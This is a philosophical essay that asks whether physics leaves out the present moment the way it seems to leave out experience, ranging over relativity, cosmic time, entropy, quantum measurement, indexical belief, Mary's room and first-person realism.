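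Alice and Bob pass the lamp post at the same instant, walking at the same pace in opposite directions. Alice's "now" in Andromeda is three days later than Ted's, and Bob's is three days earlier. If the Andromedans launch a fleet to invade Earth at Ted's "now", it left three days ago according to Alice and will leave in three days according to Bob. The invasion example comes from the physicist Roger Penrose, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells his version. Penrose asks how the outcome can still be uncertain for one walker if it is already settled for the other. According to Münster, the most serious problem in the philosophy of time is that there is no unambiguous answer to whether a distant event has happened yet.

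The puzzle is easy to exaggerate, though. None of the three can see the launch, and when they meet they all receive the same 2.5-million-year-old light from Andromeda. If Alice turns round and walks the other way, her "now" in Andromeda shifts back six days, but this has no effect on the Andromedans.

The disagreement also has a limit. As v approaches c, the shift approaches x/c, which for Andromeda is 2.5 million years. Observers passing the lamp post can therefore disagree only about events in Andromeda within 2.5 million years of Ted's "now", in either direction. They all agree that earlier events, whose light could already have reached the lamp post, are in the past, and that later events, which light from the lamp post could reach, are in the future. Physicists call this boundary the *light cone* of the meeting. It is the set of events that a flash of light could connect with the meeting,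 and everyone agrees on where it lies. Since nothing travels faster than light, events outside the cone can neither affect the meeting nor be affected by it.

### Are all events equally real?

In 1966 the physicist Wim Rietdijk argued that relativity leaves no room for an open future. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had read a similar argument to the American Physical Society that January, and published it the next year as *Time and Physical Geometry*. He assumes that "I-now am real" and that at least one other observer, who may be moving relative to him, is real too. His most important assumption is that no observer is privileged: if standing in some relation to me now makes things real, standing in that relation to any other real observer must make them real too. The argument applies to Andromeda as follows.

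1. Alice is real as she passes the lamp post, and so is everything simultaneous with her by her own reckoning.
2. This includes Carol, an Andromedan who is walking towards Earth at 1 metre per second, three days after Ted's "now".
3. Alice is not privileged, so everything simultaneous with Carol by Carol's reckoning is real too.
4. On Earth, Carol's "now" falls three days later again, six days after Alice passed the lamp post. Something six days in Alice's future is therefore already real.

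The same reasoning can be applied to any event by choosing other speeds and distances. Rietdijk's version needs only two people. The second person is simultaneous with the first in one reference frame and with the first person's later self in another, so the later self is as real as the earlier one. *Eternalism and the Problem of Hyperplanes* (2022) sets out this version in Rietdijk's own notation.

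The weak point is the link between steps 2 and 3. Simultaneity is *transitive* for any one observer, meaning that if A is simultaneous with B and B with C, then A is simultaneous with C. But the argument combines the simultaneity judgments of two observers in relative motion. Wüthrich shows that if this were legitimate, Alice's passing the lamp post would be simultaneous with something six days later at the same lamp post, although all observers agree that one comes after the other. Rietdijk and Putnam took this absurdity as a reason to stop tying reality to simultaneity, but one could equally well refuse to combine the two observers' judgments.

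But refusing creates a problem for presentists, who hold that only what is present exists. If what is present depends on how one is moving, then so does what exists. The logician Kurt Gödel thought that making existence relative in this way would destroy the concept. *Time and Reality of Worldtubes* (2008) defends Rietdijk and Putnam on these grounds, pointing out that their target was the old view that the world consists of a single class of simultaneous events. Their argument is strong against that view, but it doesn't establish the block universe, because there may be other ways to say what has and has not happened. Rovelli (2019) adds in *Neither Presentism nor Eternalism* that Einstein discovered that simultaneity at a distance is only a convention, not that there are many rival presents, so simultaneity cannot settle what is real. Putnam himself wrote in 2008 that whether the past and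 future are real is a pseudo-question.

### Stein's reply

The philosopher Howard Stein argued in 1968, and again in 1991, that we should define what has already happened using the light cone, without mentioning simultaneity. Let Rxy mean that event y is already definite as of event x. Stein requires that R be transitive, that every event be definite as of itself, and that at least one event not be definite as of some other, so that the future can be open. The definition may use only the geometry of spacetime, including the distinction between its past and future directions, and not anyone's state of motion. The relation that holds when y lies in or on the past light cone of x meets all these conditions. *What becomes of a causal set* (Wüthrich and Callender, 2015) gives the stronger form of the theorem, which states that any other relation that respects the geometry either is trivial or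 holds between all events, unless it swaps past and future.

In the story, Alice, Bob and Ted meet at a single event, so they share a past light cone and agree that the launch is not yet definite. It becomes definite at the lamp post about 2.5 million years later, when light from the launch arrives there. Putnam's chain never starts, because Carol is not definite as of Alice's passing the lamp post.

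This refutes the claim that relativity rules out every notion of an open future. But on this account an event's present contains only the event itself, because if two different events were each definite as of the other, R would have to hold between all events. Craig Callender thinks the weakest possible requirement on becoming is that an event share its present with at least one other event. Wüthrich and Callender conclude that dividing up the events of spacetime and calling the division "becoming" doesn't entirely remove the difficulty relativity raises.

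Defenders of Stein can soften this by allowing a present to last a few seconds, as it seems to in experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes one proposal in which the present includes every event that a signal sent at the start of the interval could reach in time for a reply to return by the end. A three-second present extends 450,000 kilometres in every direction, which includes the Moon. Two people on the telephone can therefore share a present for all practical purposes.

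None of this reveals which moment is the present, because Stein's relation and Putnam's argument both need somebody to supply the "now" from outside the physics. Stein's relation specifies what is definite *as of* x, and x can be any event, including Alice's birth or her funeral. Putnam's argument begins with "I-now", and he notes that the assumption changes each time he announces it.

### Cosmic time

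Special relativity leaves out gravity. In Einstein's general theory of relativity (1915), matter curves spacetime, and how matter is spread out can make one division of spacetime into slices more natural than the others. The standard models of cosmology treat the universe as looking the same from every place and in every direction. In 1944, A. G. Walker proved that in a universe with exactly this symmetry, one can divide spacetime into slices of space, each with the same curvature throughout. Only one way of slicing has this property, and the parameter that orders the slices is called *cosmic time*. A clock that has moved with the average expansion since the Big Bang would show cosmic time.

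In 1936 the astronomer James Jeans concluded, with relief, that past, present and future have objective meanings after all, and that "we are free to believe that time is real".

Gödel pointed out in 1949 that because matter in the real universe is lumpy, one can define cosmic time only by averaging over large regions, whose size someone has to choose. He doubted that any choice had enough merit to make the result the one true time. He had also found solutions of Einstein's equations in which all matter rotates, and in these universes spacetime cannot be sliced into moments of cosmic time. In *The World According to Quantum Mechanics*, Mohrhoff distinguishes a slicing that is special because of how our universe's history happened to go from one that the laws themselves require. Astronomers have evidence only for the first kind.

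Wüthrich adds that cosmic time poorly matches anyone's sense of the present. A slice includes regions whose light will take billions of years to reach us, so we could not tell from it which distant events belong to our present. An observer who constructed a present from the spatial directions at right angles to their path through spacetime would also get a different slice. In many expanding universes, that slice would bend back towards the Big Bang far from the observer.

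Even a perfect slicing only restores Newton's layers, none of which was marked as the present. Cosmologists calculate that the universe is about 13.8 billion years old by combining their theory with measurements, such as the temperature of the radiation left over from the early universe, so the theory alone doesn't determine which moment is the present. Astronomers living when the distances between galaxies were half what they are today would have measured twice that temperature and correctly calculated a lower age.

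In *Time and causality in quantum gravity*, Anastopoulos (2026) divides the idea of time into order, duration and the present. In general relativity, light cones give an order of events and clocks measure durations along particular paths, but there is no present that is independent of observers.

### Why entropy doesn't help

Order can have a direction, and the best-known source of one is entropy, which never decreases in a closed system. Ludwig Boltzmann's formula for it is

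S = k ln W

where S is the entropy, k is a constant and W measures how many microscopic arrangements would look the same from outside. Suppose a gas of N molecules fills the left half of a box and someone removes the partition. Each molecule now has twice as much room, so W grows by a factor of 2 to the power N, and S grows by Nk ln 2. With only 100 molecules, the factor is already about 10³⁰, which is why nobody sees a gas gather itself back into one half of a box.

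In 1876, Josef Loschmidt objected to Boltzmann's proof that the entropy of a gas increases, because reversing the velocity of every molecule gives an equally lawful motion in which entropy decreases. Romero (2011) recounts in *Philosophical problems of space-time theories* that S. H. Burbury later traced the proof's asymmetry to its assumption that molecules move independently before they collide but not afterwards. The increase in entropy therefore comes from how the gas started out. Romero describes irreversible processes as asymmetries *in* spacetime, which a block universe can contain.

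Someone with a shuffled pile of photographs of the box could use entropy to put them in order, from gas filling half the box to gas spread evenly, but not to tell which photograph, if any, shows the box as it is now. Conversely, a gas that spread out long ago no longer gives time a direction, yet if A-theorists are right, one moment in its later history is present.

### Does measurement single out a moment?

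Quantum mechanics looks more promising. Between measurements, a quantum state changes smoothly, and the change is reversible in principle. On some interpretations, a measurement *collapses* the state, replacing a range of possible outcomes with a single actual one, and the old state can't be recovered from the new one. Werner Heisenberg described measurement as a transition from the possible to the actual, and later writers have identified this transition with the present. Anastopoulos thinks that if they are right, explaining the present is part of the unsolved problem of what happens in a measurement. He also notes that physicists have no agreed way to represent a moving "now", either in mathematics or in the laboratory.

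One obstacle is that collapse may not happen, as in the many-worlds interpretation and Bohmian mechanics. Another is that a collapse involving distant particles seems to require a fact about what happens at the same time in different places. The philosopher John Lucas embraced this, and wrote of "a worldwide tide of actualization" that fixes an absolute present. Most physicists regard the resulting conflict with relativity as a defect. Wüthrich cites a 2008 experiment that looked for a privileged state of motion behind quantum correlations and found no sign of one. He also cites a 2006 theory by Roderich Tumulka in which collapses need no preferred slicing.

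Suppose, though, that collapses are real and that everyone agrees on when they happen. If a detector registers the decay of a radioactive nucleus at t = 3 hours, the collapse separates earlier times, when the decay was only possible, from later times, when it is a fact. Another nucleus that decays at t = 5 hours divides time in the same way at that point, so neither division picks out the present. Mohrhoff argues that if a measurement at t = 3 gave a certain result, it always was and always will be true that it did, so it makes no sense to ask when the result became actual. His argument depends on the view that a quantum state is only a tool for calculating probabilities, which believers in collapse reject. But although they can date every collapse, their theory does not mark any of them as the one happening now.

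The same difficulty recurs in theories that physicists have designed to include a present. *Becoming, Duration, and the Evolving Block Universe* (Cangiotti, 2026) describes one of the most developed, George Ellis's proposal that spacetime grows as collapses turn possibilities into facts. Ellis's mathematics describes a series of ever larger blocks, one for each value of a time parameter. To solve the equations up to the "present value" of that parameter, a physicist has to supply the value.

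## Is the missing present the same kind of gap as missing experience?

A physicist who needs the present value for Ellis's equations has to look at a clock or a calendar. Similarly, a traveller can know a timetable by heart and still not know whether the train has left. Some philosophers think that this kind of ignorance also explains why physics seems to leave out experience. If they are right, the two omissions have a common source, and neither has to be a gap in the physical facts. Others accept the common source but conclude that the present and the experiencing self are both real and missing from physics.

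### Knowing everything except where one is

Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, describes a professor who wants to be on time for a department meeting and correctly believes that it starts at noon. At noon he is sitting motionless in his office, but then he suddenly sets off. His belief that the meeting starts at noon can't explain why he moves when he does, because he held it all along. He moves because he comes to believe that the meeting starts *now*. Yet in a later version of the story, Perry points out that "the meeting starts at noon" and "the meeting starts now", said at noon, seem to express the same proposition about the same time.

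"I" and "here" work in the same way. Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised he was that shopper. Someone who wrote a guidebook to a wilderness can get lost there because he isn't sure which of three lakes he is standing beside. Two lost campers might agree about which sentences in that guidebook are true and still disagree about where they are. Perry calls beliefs about where, when and who one is "locating beliefs".

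Perry argues that words like "I" are not abbreviations for descriptions the thinker has in mind. Suppose he thinks of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi. Believing that this philosopher is making a mess would lead him to check his own cart only if he also believed that *he* was the philosopher, and that belief again requires "I". The description might also be wrong. He could have forgotten that he had shaved and gone to a different supermarket, and his belief that he was making a mess would still be true.

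All these people lack ordinary information, and more of it might help them, but in 1979 David Lewis described a case in which it wouldn't. List (2023) retells it in *The first-personal argument against physicalism*. Two gods know everything about their world that can be put into words without indexicals such as "I" and "now". They know that one god lives on mountain A and the other on mountain B, and what each does there. Yet "neither one knows which of the two he is". A god who knew the whole history of the universe but not the date would similarly not know which moment in it was now.

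### Thank goodness

In 1959 the philosopher Arthur Prior based an argument for the A-theory on relief. After a painful experience, people say "Thank goodness that's over!", and this seems reasonable. They might have known beforehand that the pain ends at 5.23 p.m. on 20 October 1998 (the philosopher Theodore Sider's example) without feeling any relief, so that fact can't be what they are thankful for. If all facts are tenseless, they are the same before and after the pain. Prior concluded that the B-theory leaves out what people are relieved about, which is that the pain is past.

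Builes, in *Eight Arguments for First-Person Realism*, gives a parallel to Prior's argument. A patient wakes up alone in a hospital room with no memories. He hears over the intercom that there are two patients, David and Bob, both with amnesia, and that Bob will have a very painful operation at noon and David won't. Noon comes, nothing happens, and the patient says "Thank goodness I'm David!" He already knew that Bob would have the operation and David wouldn't, so his relief seems to be about a further fact, "I am David". Sider and others treat the parallel as a reason to reject Prior's argument, because they don't believe there are further facts about who one is. Builes answers that one can instead accept both arguments.

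*The Personalized A-Theory of Time and Perspective* (Conitzer, 2020) applies Prior's argument to someone else's pain. Suppose your friend John is on a two-month retreat and can't be reached. Halfway through, you remember that he always gets a headache at about this time of year, which lasts either one day or two. You hope it lasts only one, but Conitzer finds that it doesn't matter to you whether John has the headache today or had it yesterday. An A-theorist who thinks that relief is about the present as such would expect it to matter.

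In a 2008 experiment by Caruso and colleagues, which Conitzer cites, people who imagined doing a task in the future thought they should be paid more for it than people who imagined having done it in the past. The difference disappeared when the task was someone else's. So we seem to care whether something is past or future mainly when it happens to us.

This is evidence against using relief to argue for a present that everyone shares. It is weaker evidence for a metaphysically special self, because people might just be selfish. Conitzer replies that relief about one's own past pain might equally be callousness towards one's past self. That makes the two cases parallel, but a B-theorist can accept the parallel and say that neither attitude shows that the self or the present is metaphysically special.

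### Could Mary's discovery be like the professor's?

In a 2001 book, Perry applied his account of indexicals to Mary. Before she leaves her black-and-white room, she knows that red things cause a certain kind of experience. When she sees something red, she can attend to her experience and think of it as "*this* kind of experience". On Perry's account, she has learned something in much the way the professor did at noon. A B-theorist doesn't think the professor's discovery shows that physics had missed a fact about noon, and a physicalist can say the same about Mary's discovery.

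Chalmers (2004), in *Imagination, Indexicality, and Intensions*, gives two replies, the first being that Mary's discovery involves more than pointing. Suppose Jill tells Jack she will show him her favourite shape, then shows him a circle. Jack can think "Jill's favourite shape is *this*", "Jill's favourite shape is a circle", and "this is a circle". The last thought is informative because Jack uses "this" only to point at the shape and "circle" to describe it. If Jill had shown him a square, he would have thought "this is a square".

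Mary can do the same with her experience. Let R be her concept of what the experience is like, which she acquires by having it. She can think "the experience that red things cause is this", but also "the experience that red things cause is R", and "this is R". Unlike "this is this", "this is R" is informative, so R is more than another way of pointing. If she had first seen something green, she would have thought "this is G" instead. Jack already knew about circles, whereas R is new to Mary, but Chalmers thinks this makes no difference, because we can imagine Jack acquiring the concept of a circle on the spot.

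In his response, Perry accepted that there are two concepts here. He called Mary's new one the concept of "the experience of seeing wow", and suggested that she learns "this experience is the experience of seeing red". Chalmers agrees that she learns this, but thinks it is less important than her discovery that seeing red is seeing *wow*, a piece of knowledge that contains no indexical.

The professor's case has no obvious counterpart to R. To match Mary, he would have to think "this moment is N", where N is what being present is like, and there would have to be another moment at which he would have found something different. But he would have found the same thing at eleven o'clock as he does at noon if he had attended to it then. An A-theorist can reply that noon had a special property at noon and that eleven o'clock had it an hour earlier. Even so, the professor doesn't discover what that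 property is like when he gets up from his chair.

Chalmers's other reply is a test that uses an all-knowing onlooker. If you knew every physical fact but had an exact double in another country, you might still not know whether you were A, in Australia, or B, in the United States. You would learn something when you found out. The onlooker, who also knows every physical fact but views the situation from outside, was never ignorant of anything. They know that A is in Australia and B is in the United States, "and that's that". Chalmers says the same about not knowing what time it is. The onlooker knows that the meeting starts at noon and what the professor is doing at each moment of the day, and has nothing further to learn about the professor's situation.

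An onlooker who knows every physical fact may have no more idea than Mary does of what it will be like for her, or anyone else, to see red. Chalmers concludes that the knowledge Mary lacks is about the world and isn't tied to any point of view. He also imagines giving her a map of the world with arrows marked "you are here" and "now is here", and others marked "this is here" that point to states of her own brain. The professor needs only the "now is here" arrow, but Mary could have them all, know exactly where and when she was and which brain states she was in, and still not know what it is like to see red.

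The test works well against the idea that Mary's ignorance is the same kind as the professor's, but less well against an A-theorist. The onlooker may know when everything happens on the day of the meeting and yet not know whether that day is already over. A B-theorist would say that an onlooker who lives in time is ignorant only of their own position in it, and that one outside time is ignorant of nothing, whereas an A-theorist would say that both are missing a fact. So the test can't establish that there is no objective present, but it does show that ignorance of one's own location is enough to explain the professor's case and does not explain Mary's.

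### Are indexical truths a fair exception?

Chalmers nonetheless argues from a gap in knowledge to a gap in the physical facts when the gap is about experience, but not when it is about "I" or "now". He was less sure of this distinction in his 1996 book *The Conscious Mind*, where he wrote that the fact that he is David Chalmers may have to be primitive, which would be a failure of explanation "analogous to the failure with consciousness". This worried him less than the failure with consciousness because the unexplained fact is so "thin" compared with the facts about experience.

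By 2012 Chalmers had a more settled view, which Builes criticises. On that view, an ideal reasoner who knew the fundamental truths could work out every other truth a priori, except for indexical truths. He thinks this exception is justified because, even in a world whose fundamental facts are all objective, we would expect some indexical truths that nobody could work out from those facts, and the objective facts themselves explain why.

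Builes argues that the objective facts lead us to expect true statements containing "I", but not indexical facts. The objective facts explain why David speaks truly when he says "I am David", but that is a fact about the word "I", and one can state it without using the word. Someone could know that many people, David included, make true statements containing "I", and add without contradiction "but I don't exist". Chalmers might answer that the objective facts at least explain why it seems to people that there are indexical facts. Builes replies that the physical facts may explain, in the same sense of "seems", why it seems to people that they are conscious. Chalmers doesn't think that such an explanation would do away with experience, so it isn't clear why it should do away with indexical facts.

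Builes is right to distinguish the truth of David's statement from the supposed fact that *I* am David. But the onlooker test gives Chalmers a reason to treat experience differently from "I" and "now". An onlooker who knows who is speaking knows what makes "I am David" true, and one who knows when someone is speaking knows what makes "it is noon now" true. An onlooker who knows everything about Mary's brain still doesn't, on the face of it, know what makes "this is R" true. This defence assumes that "I am David" needs nothing to make it true except that David is the one saying it, and a growing number of philosophers reject that assumption.

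### Facts that hold from one point of view

A *first-personal fact* is a supposed fact, such as "I am in pain", that holds from one subject's point of view and is not just a fact about a named person. List uses this notion in an argument against physicalism:

1. Some facts about experience are first-personal.
2. Physical facts, as people normally understand them, are not first-personal.
3. Facts that are not first-personal do not fix the ones that are.
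4. Therefore, the physical facts do not fix all the facts about experience.

The third premise comes from cases like Lewis's two gods. Let w be a complete objective history of their world, and let a and b be the two gods' points of view within it. "One god lives on mountain A" is true at both (w, a) and (w, b), because its truth depends only on w. "I live on mountain A" is true at (w, a) but false at (w, b). The objective facts are the same in both cases but the first-personal facts differ, so the objective facts don't fix the first-personal ones.

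We can do the same with times. Let w be the whole history of the thrown ball. Then "the ball is rising now" is true at (w, 1) and false at (w, 3), although w is the same. Tensed facts, if there are any, are therefore not fixed by tenseless ones. List mentions tensed facts as a possible exception to his second premise, since a theory that included them would contain indexical facts. He notes, however, that standard physics doesn't include them.

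Some physicalists would challenge the second premise in another way. Tim Crane and Robert Howell defend "subjective physicalism", the view that some physical facts can't be learned from any book, only by having a certain experience or being in a certain position. List replies that anyone who says this has already given up a central part of ordinary physicalism. He adds that Howell considers his own view only superficially similar to views based on indexicals.

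The first premise is the controversial one. When List says "I am in Munich", most philosophers would take him to be representing a fact that can also be stated using his name, just as they would with John's "I am in Amsterdam". List thinks this doesn't adequately capture the world as each of us finds it. He follows Thomas Nagel, who wrote in 1965 that a description of the whole world without indexicals could include everything Nagel thinks and feels and still leave out "the fact that I am Thomas Nagel".

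If the argument works, it also counts against ordinary dualism. A dualist adds experiences to the list of what exists and records who has which, but a reader still couldn't tell from that list which person on it they are.

This consequence helps show where the parallel with the present lies. Maung says in *Reconceiving the Conceivability Argument for Dualism in the Philosophy of Mind* that debates about physicalism usually concentrate on what an experience is like and set aside whose it is. List's argument is about whose it is. Two people could have exactly similar experiences of the ball, and I could still ask which of them I am, just as I could still ask which moment is now if two moments were exactly alike. Qualities of experience, such as whiteness and pain, have no counterpart in the puzzle about time.

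### Taking both omissions to be real

*First-person realism* is the view that one's own point of view is metaphysically special in some way. Builes compares it with the A-theory, which holds that the present is special, but only temporarily. Similarly, a first-person realist thinks one's own point of view is special only subjectively, because it isn't special from other points of view.

Builes supports the view with a thought experiment about two exactly similar planets, Castor and Pollux, in an otherwise empty universe. One of them is about to vanish. It is hard to be sure whether there are two possibilities here or only one, described in two ways. Now suppose that you live on one of the planets and your exact double lives on the other. It then seems obvious that there are two possibilities, because in one of them you die. A first-person realist can explain why adding "you" makes this difference.

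Several philosophers have worked out versions of the view or supplied reasons for it:

- **Kit Fine** described "first-personal realism" in 2005, in an essay on tense, without endorsing it. On this view, reality includes facts that reflect a first-person point of view as well as impersonal ones.
- **Caspar Hare** holds that there is a property of being *present*, in the sense of being there in experience, and that only the things he is aware of have it. If he and another man are both in pain, his own pain isn't merely present to him and the other man's to the other man. In his words, "Mine is present and his is absent."
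- **Benj Hellie** asks what he calls the "vertiginous question". Of all the subjects there are, why is this one, Benj Hellie, the one whose experiences are "live"? A complete list of who experiences what leaves the question open.
- **Giovanni Merlo** gives the special status to mental states. One's own pain has a character that nobody else's has, and other people count as being in pain because, from *their* points of view, they have a pain of that special sort. This avoids an awkward question for Hare, which is whether a table that is present also has a present underside and present atoms.
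- **Martin Lipman** regards subjects as standpoints from which facts hold. Some facts hold from the standpoint of one subject and not from that of another.

Conitzer illustrates Hellie's question with a virtual-reality headset connected to a simulated world. The code that determines the world's physics doesn't determine which simulated character's view appears in the headset, so another part of the code has to.

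Conitzer also argues that A-theorists in particular should accept a privileged self. Many of them start from the thought that a current experience is happening in an absolute sense, while yesterday's wait at airport security is not. But someone else's breakfast in Australia isn't happening in that sense either, even if it is taking place right now. If an A-theorist replies that the breakfast just isn't present *to me*, a B-theorist can reply that the wait just isn't present *today*. Conitzer concludes that if anything is special, it is a single person at a single time, the "I-Now".

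Conitzer finds that this combined view avoids some of the trouble relativity causes A-theorists. An ordinary A-theorist needs a fact about what is happening now in Andromeda. The I-Now is where one observer is, so it requires no such fact, and neither does Einstein's puzzle as Mermin describes it. If he is right, the missing present and the missing subject are both part of a single missing fact about which experience is live. But he doesn't claim to have shown that there is such a fact, and he leaves open whether we should accept both a special present and a special self, or neither.

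### Why the facts don't fit together

Suppose Alice has a toothache and Ted doesn't. For a first-person realist, "I have a toothache" is a fact from Alice's perspective, and "I don't have a toothache" is a fact from Ted's. *A quadrilemma for theories of consciousness* (List 2024) shows that such facts conflict with three claims that nearly everyone accepts. *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism* (DeBrota and List 2026) adds a fourth claim, which the earlier paper treated as part of what first-personal facts are.

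1. *First-personal realism*: every conscious subject has some first-personal facts.
2. *Non-solipsism*: there is more than one conscious subject. Alice and Ted are both conscious, so both have first-personal facts.
3. *Non-relationalism*: facts hold outright, and not merely relative to something. So it is a fact that I have a toothache, and it is a fact that I don't.
4. These can't both hold from any single point of view, because nobody both has and doesn't have a toothache.
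5. *One world*: reality consists of a single world. That world therefore contains both facts.
6. *Non-fragmentation*: all the facts in a world can hold together. But these two can't, which is a contradiction.

To make the conflict general, List uses the complete states of two subjects. If X is everything I am experiencing and Y is everything you are experiencing, and these differ, no single subject could be in both states. DeBrota and List group non-relationalism, one world and non-fragmentation under the name *objectivism*. In their shorter version of the result, first-personal realism, non-solipsism and objectivism can't all be true, although any two of them can.

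A natural objection is that the facts conflict only because we have described them carelessly. From Alice's point of view it is true to say "I have a toothache", and from Ted's it is true to say "I don't". These facts are compatible. List agrees, but he points out that they hold from everybody's point of view and so aren't first-personal. Lewis's gods, for example, know all facts of this kind and still don't know which god they are.

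The reply is correct, given what List means by a first-personal fact. It also shows how much he is asking people to accept. One can believe that every experience is *someone's*, which is the part that seems undeniable, while accepting only the compatible facts. List concedes that the contradiction should make us reconsider how plausible each claim was.

The same steps lead to a contradiction about time if we replace subjects with moments. If it rains on Monday and is dry on Tuesday, "it is raining" and "it isn't raining" can't both be facts outright in a single coherent world. The ways of avoiding the contradiction also correspond:

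| Way out | Subjects | Times |
|---|---|---|
| Only one is special | Only my experiences are present | Only one moment is present, as most A-theorists say |
| The facts are relative | I have a toothache relative to Alice | It is raining relative to Monday |
| Reality is fragmented | Facts for different subjects don't fit together | Facts for different moments don't fit together |
| There are many worlds | Each subject has a world | Each moment has a world |
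| There are no such facts | Physicalism and ordinary dualism | The B-theory |

The logic is the same in both columns, but people's reactions differ. Most A-theorists accept that one moment is special, but hardly anyone says the same of one person. Fine called it "metaphysically preposterous" that one's own standpoint, of all those there are, should be the standpoint of reality, and he found the case of time "perplexing" in a way that the case of people is not. Part of the explanation may be that each moment becomes present in turn. Builes answers that each person's point of view is likewise special from that point of view. But this isn't quite the same, since it can be true without anything changing. Conitzer describes a version in which the I-Now jumps from one person to another, perhaps when the first dies, but he gives no reason to believe it.

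### What each way out costs

Hare avoids the contradiction by giving up non-solipsism. On his view, other people show every outward sign of feeling and thinking, and they may be in pain in a functional sense, but their pain is never present. List finds this hard to accept, because one person doesn't seem relevantly different from the rest. Hare admits that the view is strange, and finds it amazing that generations of creatures came and went while nothing was present, until one physically and psychologically unexceptional creature, Hare himself, was born. The view is also difficult to share, because each reader Hare persuades will conclude that *their own* experiences are the present ones, and so will disagree with him about which facts there are.

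Merlo's version is milder, because he holds that the question of whose point of view is special is itself subjective. On his view, my point of view is special as things are, but not as things are from your point of view. List reads this as a subtle form of solipsism, though he allows that Merlo could give up one of the other claims instead.

A second option is to treat first-personal facts as only relative. Alice has a toothache relative to Alice's point of view, and this conflicts with no other fact. DeBrota and List describe the result as a look-up table that replaces the single "book of the world". This keeps reality coherent but seems to lose what the realist wanted, because the table records what holds relative to Alice, Ted and everyone else, but not which of them I am. Fine also objected that if facts are relative to a self that isn't one of the things in the world, that self has to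 stand outside the world, which he found "barely intelligible".

According to Fine, a first-personal realist would do better to accept that reality is fragmented. On this view, all the facts hold outright, but they form coherent groups that don't fit together into a coherent whole. Lipman reaches the same conclusion from the principle that if something is the case from any subject's standpoint, then it is the case. Applied to Alice and Ted, this principle gives both "I have a toothache" and "I don't have a toothache". Lipman notes that one can restrict the principle to one's own standpoint, but the result resembles solipsism. Fragmentation has a serious drawback, because philosophers and scientists assume coherent worlds whenever they use ordinary logic or assign probabilities. DeBrota and List compare a fragmented book of the world to a postmodern novel that contradicts itself.

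List tentatively prefers to give up the claim that there is one world. *The many-worlds theory of consciousness* (List 2022) associates each subject with a "first-personally centred world". Formally, each of these worlds is one of the pairs (w, p), and List holds that all of them are real. Alice's world and Ted's share the same w and differ only in p. The objective world remains only as an abstraction, consisting of whatever all the subjective worlds have in common. Each world is coherent and each fact holds outright, but the view requires as many worlds as there are conscious creatures.

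Builes mentions a worry about both the library and the fragments. People were drawn to first-person realism by the thought that their own experiences are special in an absolute sense. If every subject's experiences are special in that subject's own world or fragment, it isn't clear that either view preserves this thought. The relative version has the same problem, so the only way to preserve the thought may be to accept some form of solipsism.

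### Support from quantum mechanics?

DeBrota and List admit that giving up objectivism might look ad hoc if consciousness were the only reason to do so, but they think quantum mechanics provides another. Suppose two experimenters far apart each measure one of a pair of entangled particles. In 1964, John Bell proved that the correlations between their results can't exceed a certain strength if three assumptions hold. The first, *locality*, is that what happens in one place doesn't depend on a measurement made far away, once we take into account whatever the particles carried with them. The second, *measurement independence*, is that the experimenters' choices of what to measure aren't correlated with each other or with the particles. The third, *realism*, is that the results correspond to objective facts with well-defined probabilities. Quantum mechanics predicts stronger correlations than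 these assumptions allow.

DeBrota and List divide realism into four claims. One is that measurement results correspond to facts of some kind, and the other three make up objectivism. These four claims, together with locality, measurement independence and the existence of more than one observer, are inconsistent with the predictions of quantum mechanics, although any six of the seven are consistent with them. So someone who accepts locality and measurement independence, and thinks that results correspond to facts and that there are other observers, has to give up objectivism here too.

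Physicists have explored similar approaches. In Carlo Rovelli's relational quantum mechanics, a measurement result is a fact only relative to the system that interacted with the measured object. Mermin has defended a version of QBism, which treats quantum mechanics as a tool for each user. In 2019 he wrote of "the plurality of worlds" that people construct from their own experience.

The parallel makes the departure from objectivism look less arbitrary, but it gives first-personal facts only limited support. Many physicists and philosophers would rather give up locality, as defenders of Bohmian mechanics do, and the argument about Alice and Ted has no comparable option. DeBrota and List also stress that the similarity is structural and that they aren't trying to explain consciousness by quantum mechanics or the reverse. Their quantum result doesn't involve the present. An experimenter's results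 could be facts relative to that experimenter even in a block universe with no moment marked as now.

### Doing without first-personal facts

Most philosophers of mind escape the contradiction in the remaining way, by denying that there are any first-personal facts. This keeps one coherent world that everybody shares, but it means that "I am Thomas Nagel", when Nagel says it, reports no fact that an onlooker couldn't state, and that Hellie's question has only the trivial answer that Benj Hellie is Benj Hellie. List thinks that philosophers who accept this are anti-realists about something essential to experience, whether or not they admit it. They can answer that they don't deny anyone's pain, only that there is a further fact about whose pain it is once the onlooker knows who has it.

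A philosopher who takes this way out for "I" has little reason to reject it for "now", so they need another argument if they want to be an A-theorist. But taking it doesn't commit them to physicalism. List groups Chalmers's dualism with physicalism here because both include only facts that hold from every point of view. For Chalmers, what it is like for Mary to see red is one of those facts, and it is still missing from the physical account after every "I" and "now" has been replaced with a name and a date.

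## Do the omissions belong to our models rather than to the world?

A street map can be accurate and complete without a "you are here" mark, because the mark adds no information about the streets. If physical theories are like maps, someone who complains that physics leaves out the present may be mistaking a feature of theories for a gap in the world. Many physicalists give a related answer about experience. They hold that people think about the same brain state in two very different ways, so the gap is in their thinking rather than in the world.

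### Finding oneself on a map

In *From Vicious Circle to Infinite Regress and Back Again*, the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen describes someone who is lost and buys a map, which is no help until they know where they are on it. Printing a "You are here" arrow on the map doesn't solve the problem, because someone might find the map in a gutter, far from the spot the arrow points to. Instructions for using the arrow don't solve it either, since the reader still has to supply the premise "I am in front of this map". Van Fraassen concludes that no map can contain the extra information its user needs. A bigger map could show where someone stood reading the small one, but anyone using the bigger map would have to locate themselves on it too.

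Van Fraassen thinks that theories are similar. A theory in mathematical physics is by itself a piece of mathematics, and he points out that adding an axiom stating that the other axioms are true of reality doesn't help. The people who use the theory have to connect it to reality. In his 2008 book on scientific representation, he says that a person could know something that no scientific theory could express, namely "something expressed only by an indexical proposition".

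*Review of van Fraassen's Scientific Representation* (2010), which quotes this passage, objects that if representing the world always involves indexical knowledge, and no theory can contain such knowledge, there can be no scientific theory of representation. But the map argument may need only a weaker claim, which the review distinguishes from this one, that having an ability is not the same as having a description of it. For example, a psychologist could be lost even if she could describe exactly how people find their way with maps.

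The philosopher Jenann Ismael has built an account of the mind around self-location. In *The Situated Self*, she compares the events that physics describes to locations on a map, and asks where on it we should look for the creatures who drew it. A review of the book explains part of her answer with the red dot on a map in a shopping mall. The dot refers to a place partly by being at that place. If someone moved the map to another wall, the dot would mislead people even though the drawing hadn't changed.

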